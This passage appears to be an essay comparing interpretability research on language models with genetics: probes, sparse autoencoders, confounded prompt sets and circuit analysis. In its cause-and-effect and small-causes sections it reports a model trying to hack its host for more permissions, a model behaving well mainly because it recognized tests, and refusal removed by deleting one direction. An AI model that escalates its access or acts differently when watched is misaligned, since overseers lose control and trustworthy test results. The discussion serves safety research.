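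An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers would prefer to read a model's connections directly from its weights, which apply to every prompt, but superposition makes this difficult. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model that represents each token with 256 numbers and chooses among 4,096 possible next tokens. The connection from one token to another depends on how much two vectors in this 256-dimensional space overlap. Two random vectors of length 1 have an overlap of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/16. Among 4,096 such overlaps, the largest is likely to be about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so some strong connections will exist by accident.

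In the real model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only ever made the predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweighed it. To find the connections that matter, the researchers measured

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where a is the connection's contribution to each possible next token's logit and p is the model's probability for each token. If a connection adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001, its effectiveness is about 0.00002. If it adds only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3, its effectiveness is about 0.026, more than a thousand times greater.

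This ranking moved "utions" far down the list and plausible endings to the top. The researchers could remove the least effective 70% of connections with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model had only 2.9 million parameters, and writing out every connection had produced about 331 million connections. Even those that clearly helped outnumbered the original parameters. The measure is also an average over ordinary text, so a connection that matters only in rare situations will rank low, just as a rare feature may not get a latent.

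Deng and Jin built a "connectome" of Gemma 3 by linking features that are active on the same tokens, without using the weights. In both models, the networks had four properties also found in the cortex, including tightly linked communities and a few highly connected hubs. The hubs and communities had interpretable meanings. But a connectome in neuroscience records physical connections, whereas these links are correlations, and two features can be active together without either affecting the other. Words about the same subject also tend to occur together, so features might form communities even in a network with random weights. Running the same analysis on such a network would show how much of the resemblance to the cortex comes from training.

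## Where the comparison with model internals holds and where it breaks

Lessons from genetics apply to interpretability only where the two kinds of research work alike. The table pairs each element of a genetic study with its closest counterpart in a language model.

| In genetics | Closest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A person in a study | A prompt, or one of several models | All prompts run through the same weights |
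| The chip that measures variants | The dictionary of an SAE | Another training run gives different latents |
| A genome-wide scan for a trait | A search for latents that go with a behaviour | Researchers can test the hits by changing them |
| A candidate-gene study | A test of one head or neuron chosen beforehand | Anyone can repeat it on the same model |
| A polygenic score | A probe | Researchers can also steer along a probe's direction |
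| Differences in ancestry | A biased set of prompts | Researchers can write matched prompts |
| A person's DNA | The weights, which stay fixed, or the activations, which do not | An activation can be an effect of the behaviour |

### What takes the place of a person

A genome-wide scan compares many people who differ in one chosen trait. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a single model without choosing a trait to study, so the SAE is more like the genotyping chip than the scan. A later search through the SAE's latents, such as OpenAI's search for the causes of emergent misalignment, is the counterpart of the scan.

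A search through model internals has no obvious equivalent of the individual people in a genetic study. Comparing prompts is like measuring one person under many conditions. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, like a genome, while activations change with the prompt, much as gene activity changes with what a cell is doing. A pattern that holds across a million prompts may therefore be true of only one model. OpenAI compared nine misaligned models, but all nine came from GPT-4o, so they were more like siblings than a sample of unrelated people.

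A scan across independently trained models would be impractical for most behaviours. Even if one feature explained half of the variation in a behaviour among models, which would be an enormous effect in genetics, researchers would need at least 40 models to detect it at the genome-wide threshold, by the exact version of the sample-size formula. They would also have to identify the same feature in every model.

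Whether researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next depends on what Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, calls universality, the tendency of different networks to learn the same features. If universality is strong, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it is weak, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah reports that many features recur across vision models.

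Different SAE training runs on the same model produce different sets of latents. A researcher who cannot find a latent in a new set can still test the original latent's direction on new prompts, as long as the model is available.

A dictionary's dependence on its training run matters more for negative results. If no latent in a dictionary is associated with deception, another run might have produced one that is. Some dictionaries also miss things known to exist. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Tan looked for refusal in SAEs trained on a base model (one that has not learned to act as an assistant) and found nothing interesting. He says others have confirmed that such SAEs miss the refusal direction.

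### The probe as a polygenic score

Candidate-gene researchers guessed in advance where in the genome to look. A researcher who trains a probe for deception also chooses something in advance, the concept, but doesn't have to guess where within a layer to look, because training can give weight to any of the layer's thousands of numbers.

In this respect, a probe is more like a polygenic score. Both add up many measurements, each multiplied by a weight that researchers estimate from data:

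$$\text{polygenic score} = \sum_i \beta_i\,g_i, \qquad \text{probe score} = \sum_i w_i\,x_i + b$$

Here gᵢ is how many copies of a given DNA letter a person has at position i, and xᵢ is the i-th activation. In the simplest polygenic scores, each β comes from a separate test of one variant. Anthropic's probe for evaluation awareness was similar in that each weight was the average difference in one activation between two sets of prompts.

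Probes and polygenic scores also share the weakness that both can rely on correlates. A variant can improve a score just because people inherit it together with one that affects the trait, and a probe can succeed by using features that usually accompany the concept. Olah's example is a vision network that detects dog heads. The layer before the dog-head detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these into an accurate dog detector, even if that layer has no feature for dog heads.

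Suppose each of three such detectors is active in 90% of images with a dog's head and 10% of images without one, independently of the others. A probe that predicts a dog's head when at least two are active will be right 97% of the time. It may do much worse on pictures of other furry animals.

Polygenic scores become less accurate in populations with different patterns of inheritance, and a probe can fail in a similar way when applied to new kinds of text. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports such a failure in a small pilot on a Gemma 2 model. On unfamiliar data, the probe had a Brier score, a measure of error that is 0 for perfect predictions, of 0.501. This was no better than chance, while predictions based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104. But DeepMind's probe for harmful requests remained almost perfect on new data, so the problem does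 not affect every probe.

### Biased sets of prompts

A search through a million latents needs about the same significance threshold as a genome-wide scan. For the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives a threshold of about 2 in 100 million. But large samples are much easier to obtain in interpretability research. By the earlier formula, researchers need about 400,000 prompts to detect a latent that explains 0.01% of the variation in a behaviour. Geneticists had to recruit that many people, whereas a laboratory can generate the prompts and grade the answers automatically.

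With this many prompts, biased selection is a greater danger than chance. Suppose researchers take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and 30% of the harmful requests but 20% of the harmless ones end in a question mark. A latent that responds to question marks will be associated with harm. With 100 prompts of each kind, its test statistic will average about 1.6, and the researchers will probably ignore it. With 10,000 of each, it will average about 16, three times what the genome-wide threshold requires. A larger sample makes the false association look more certain, as it does when cases and controls differ in ancestry.

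In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe two findings that depended on the inputs used. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT and noticed a clear pattern. When they used a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to perform a certain task. These parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

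Geneticists can correct for ancestry because they measure variants across the whole genome, most of which have nothing to do with the trait. The same correction may not work for latents. Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject, tone and vocabulary, so a large share of all latents may activate differently on them. Researchers would then have no large group of clearly irrelevant latents to use as a baseline.

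Interpretability researchers can also reduce confounding by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the property they care about. Risch and Merikangas's family test worked similarly. It compared two copies of the variant from the same parent, so differences in ancestry could not bias the result. But a child inherits one of those copies at random, while a person who edits a prompt may change more than they intended and may overlook some of the situations in which the concept matters.

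### Cause and effect

A disease cannot change the DNA a person was born with, but a behaviour can change a model's activations. For any one token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so activity in a later layer cannot explain activity in an earlier one. But the model reads each token it has written before producing the next. Once it has started to write an insult, latents related to insults may be active because of the words already written. Measuring activations before the answer begins avoids this problem.

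A latent can also be associated with a bad behaviour because it helps prevent it. Anthropic found that latents for security risks and unsafe code were active when Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the model became more aggressive when Anthropic suppressed these latents. They apparently contributed to reasoning such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". Someone who suppressed them because of the association alone would have made the model less safe.

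Researchers can experiment directly on a model's components, which is a major advantage over geneticists, who cannot edit a variant in thousands of people to see whether their height changes. But a model's other parts may compensate for the change. McGrath and others (2023), cited by Méloux and colleagues, disabled parts of a model that seemed to cause a behaviour and found that the behaviour hardly changed. They called this the hydra effect, and the backup heads in the name circuit are an example. A component may therefore be important when the model is running normally even if disabling it has no effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) lists such self-repair among the reasons why a complete account of a model still seems far out of reach.

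### Rare mechanisms

Geneticists who study height want to explain differences across a whole population, whereas safety researchers often want to know whether a model contains one dangerous mechanism, even if it rarely operates. If the mechanism operates on one prompt in a million, there is a 67% chance that it will not operate at all in a sample of 400,000 random prompts. In that case, ranking latents by their average effect on the sample could not reveal it.

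Research on rare inherited diseases is a better precedent for studying a model's rare misbehavior than a genome-wide study of height. Geneticists found the PCSK9 mutations by studying families with very high cholesterol instead of a sample of the general population. Similarly, interpretability researchers can start with the few conversations in which a model misbehaved and look for what was different about them.

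This requires at least one known case of the dangerous behaviour. If the model has never shown it, researchers have to guess what might trigger it, or understand the model well enough to notice the mechanism without seeing it operate.

### Whether behaviours have many small causes

Candidate-gene studies of depression failed partly because each variant has a tiny effect. If a model's behaviours also result from thousands of tiny contributions, researchers who choose a single component to test may do no better.

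Some behaviours appear simpler. Arditi and colleagues made chat models comply with harmful requests by removing one direction. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in the existing tests, but largely because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues caution that researchers using this method must check that the misbehaviour is not a side effect of the intervention.

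A single direction in a model need not be a single cause, because it is a weighted sum of many activations, just as a polygenic score is a weighted sum of many variants. If geneticists could edit all the variants that affect height at once, they could make a person much taller, although each variant has a tiny effect. To find out whether refusal has a simple cause, researchers also need to know how many parts of the model contribute to the refusal direction and how many respond to it. Tan looked for a refusal circuit in a small Gemma model and found little of interest. This could be because many parts each contribute a little to the direction, much as many peripheral genes act through a few core genes in the omnigenic model.

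The name circuit in GPT-2 small falls somewhere in between. It has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and does not explain the MLP layers. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares it with circuits in models that his team trained to have sparse connections, where only about half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The smaller circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text instead of over sentences from the task.

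Gao acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. But if the behaviours are similar in complexity, the number of parts involved depends on how developers train a model as well as on what it does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect much less simplicity in large models. They describe complex systems as having "countless weak nonlinear connections" and point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This could mean that each layer contributes little or that other layers compensate for the missing ones.

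The genetic evidence gives only a weak reason to expect tiny effects in models. Common variants have small effects partly because natural selection keeps harmful variants with large effects rare. Training does not similarly tend to remove useful components with large effects. A common variant is also only a small difference between two working genomes. Disabling an attention head is more like disabling a gene, which can have a large effect even if the common variants near it have small ones, as with NPR2 and height.

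The number of components that produce a behaviour probably differs between behaviours. Researchers could measure it by ranking components on one set of prompts, then counting how many of the top ones they need to reproduce 90% of the behaviour on new prompts. Published examples may make behaviours look simpler than they usually are, because researchers are more likely to finish and publish a study if they find something simple. Tan wrote at the end of 2024 that the name circuit was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model. He argued that if mechanistic interpretability worked well, researchers should already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with 7 billion parameters. They may not have done so because neat circuits are rare or because the methods for finding them are poor.

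### Mapping everything from the bottom up

Olah wants to start with features and small circuits, without a theory of the whole model. A network performs many computations that correlate with any plausible hypothesis, as in the dog-head example, so researchers can easily find evidence for a wrong hypothesis. If a circuit is small enough, they can check claims about it by mathematical reasoning. Olah hopes they could use such results to check claims about larger parts of the model, much as mathematicians can in principle reduce a proof to axioms, although they seldom do.

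A large model may have too many features for anyone to study individually. Olah responds that features often form families. In vision models, for example, many detectors differ only in the angle or size of what they detect, and some language models seem to have neurons for a given token in a given language. Organizing a list of features into such families could make it understandable in the way a large database is.

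Olah ultimately hopes to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing cannot prove such a claim, because a model could behave differently on inputs nobody has tried. With a complete list of features, researchers might be able to check every mechanism that could produce a lie. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

The plan depends on the list being complete, or at least on knowing what is missing from it. Current SAEs leave an error that does not seem to go away as dictionaries grow. According to one reply to Gao's essay, even a good map would not be enough, because being certain of any answer about a model requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowledge of the whole model. Researchers could settle for well-supported answers, but then it becomes unclear how the plan differs from less ambitious approaches.

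Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks partial progress towards it is worthwhile. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs and can quickly show them that several of their assumptions were wrong. Programmers who print out a few values at a time learn little from each attempt. He also thinks the field can measure its progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers use weaker tests and can move to stricter ones as their methods improve.

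*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to do the mapping. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can read, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. This approach could handle models that are too large for people to study by hand. But in 2023 Olah had already raised the concern that if researchers use AI to check whether AI is safe, they also need a reason to trust the AI that does the checking.

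### Starting from a practical problem

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind used to pursue complete reverse-engineering but now start with a problem in AI safety. They choose a long-term goal, such as preventing models from acting differently during tests. They then look for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model, and try simple methods before complicated ones. They also explore, but usually for no more than about two weeks before they look for a task that can confirm what they think they have learned.

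Their experience with SAEs contributed to this change. They spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, but could not tell how much a given improvement in these measures mattered. They learned more from comparing SAEs with other methods on specific tasks. They now advise researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset instead of relying on an SAE.

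In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to useful decisions or interventions outside the field. But candidate-gene researchers also started with an important practical problem, so choosing a good problem is not enough. Tests and comparisons with simpler methods could protect pragmatic researchers from similar mistakes.

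*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to measuring progress by performance on chosen tasks, because this can favour methods that beat the alternatives without helping anyone understand the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can focus too much on a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts about lying could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways success at the task could differ from success at the real goal.

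That advice helps only once researchers have a task. They could hardly have designed one for emergent misalignment before anyone knew that narrow fine-tuning could have such broad effects. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that research with a planned benefit may exclude the most important discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. They could both be right, since the most important discoveries may be a small share of all progress. The case for pragmatic research is more convincing for dealing with known problems than for finding unknown ones.

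### Starting from the whole system

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the bottom-up approach suits clockwork better than complex systems. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could explain what a modern model's terabytes of weights do, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

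They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change traits such as honesty. They call the returns from earlier interpretability research "roughly nonexistent".

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes a similar claim by listing practical results. In 2013, for instance, a new method for explaining image classifiers helped Zeiler and Fergus build one that outperformed its competitors. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. These examples show that interpretability research has had practical benefits, but most of them made models more capable rather than safer.

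Complexity is also a weaker objection to interpretability than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. The human body is a complex system too, yet geneticists found that blocking PCSK9 lowers cholesterol and that cutting one enhancer of BCL11A relieves sickle-cell disease. Safety researchers may likewise need to understand only one part of a model, even if no one can ever understand all of it.

Representation engineering also has weaknesses. Researchers usually find a direction for honesty by comparing sets of prompts, so the direction can reflect any other difference between the sets. Olah's warning about illusory evidence applies here too. The direction is also typically an average over many examples, so it can miss the same unusual cases that a short explanation would leave out.

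### Borrowing tools from network neuroscience

*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous workshop paper from 2026, also argues for studying how parts work together. It recommends methods that neuroscientists use to analyse networks in the brain, but only if researchers first specify

- which components count as nodes,
- how they measure the connections between them,
- which prompts they use,
- which randomized networks they use for comparison, and
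- what behaviour the result should predict.

The paper proposes eight hypotheses about language models and states what would count against each one. One of them concerns the "rich club", a group of highly connected nodes that are also closely connected to one another. If Φ(k) is the share of possible connections that exist among nodes with more than k connections each, the test compares it with the average for randomized networks:

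$$\Phi_{norm}(k) = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\Phi_{rand}(k)}$$

For example, 10 attention heads have 45 possible connections between them, ignoring direction. If 30 of these exist in the model, compared with an average of 20 in randomized networks, the ratio of the two is 1.5. Each node must have the same number of connections in the randomized networks as in the model, because highly connected nodes share many connections by chance. The hypothesis fails if the ratio is no greater than 1, or if the heads in the rich club are no more likely than others to matter for the model's behaviour.

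A rich club, a group of highly connected components that are also densely connected to each other, might help explain why models often recover when researchers disable an important attention head. Network analysis could also test whether refusal depends mainly on one direction or on connections spread across the model. Researchers could build comparable networks of a model's components before and after fine-tuning, then check whether changes in the connections predict changes in refusal better than changes in individual components do.

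The paper reports no experiments on language models, so the value of these methods is still unknown. It also warns that researchers can change the result by choosing how to construct the network, which weak connections to discard, whether to ignore the direction of connections, which prompts to use and which randomized networks to use. With three reasonable options for each of the five choices, they could run 243 different analyses and report the most favourable one. Stating in advance what would refute a hypothesis prevents this only if they also fix their analysis choices in advance, as Border and colleagues did for their main analyses of the depression genes.
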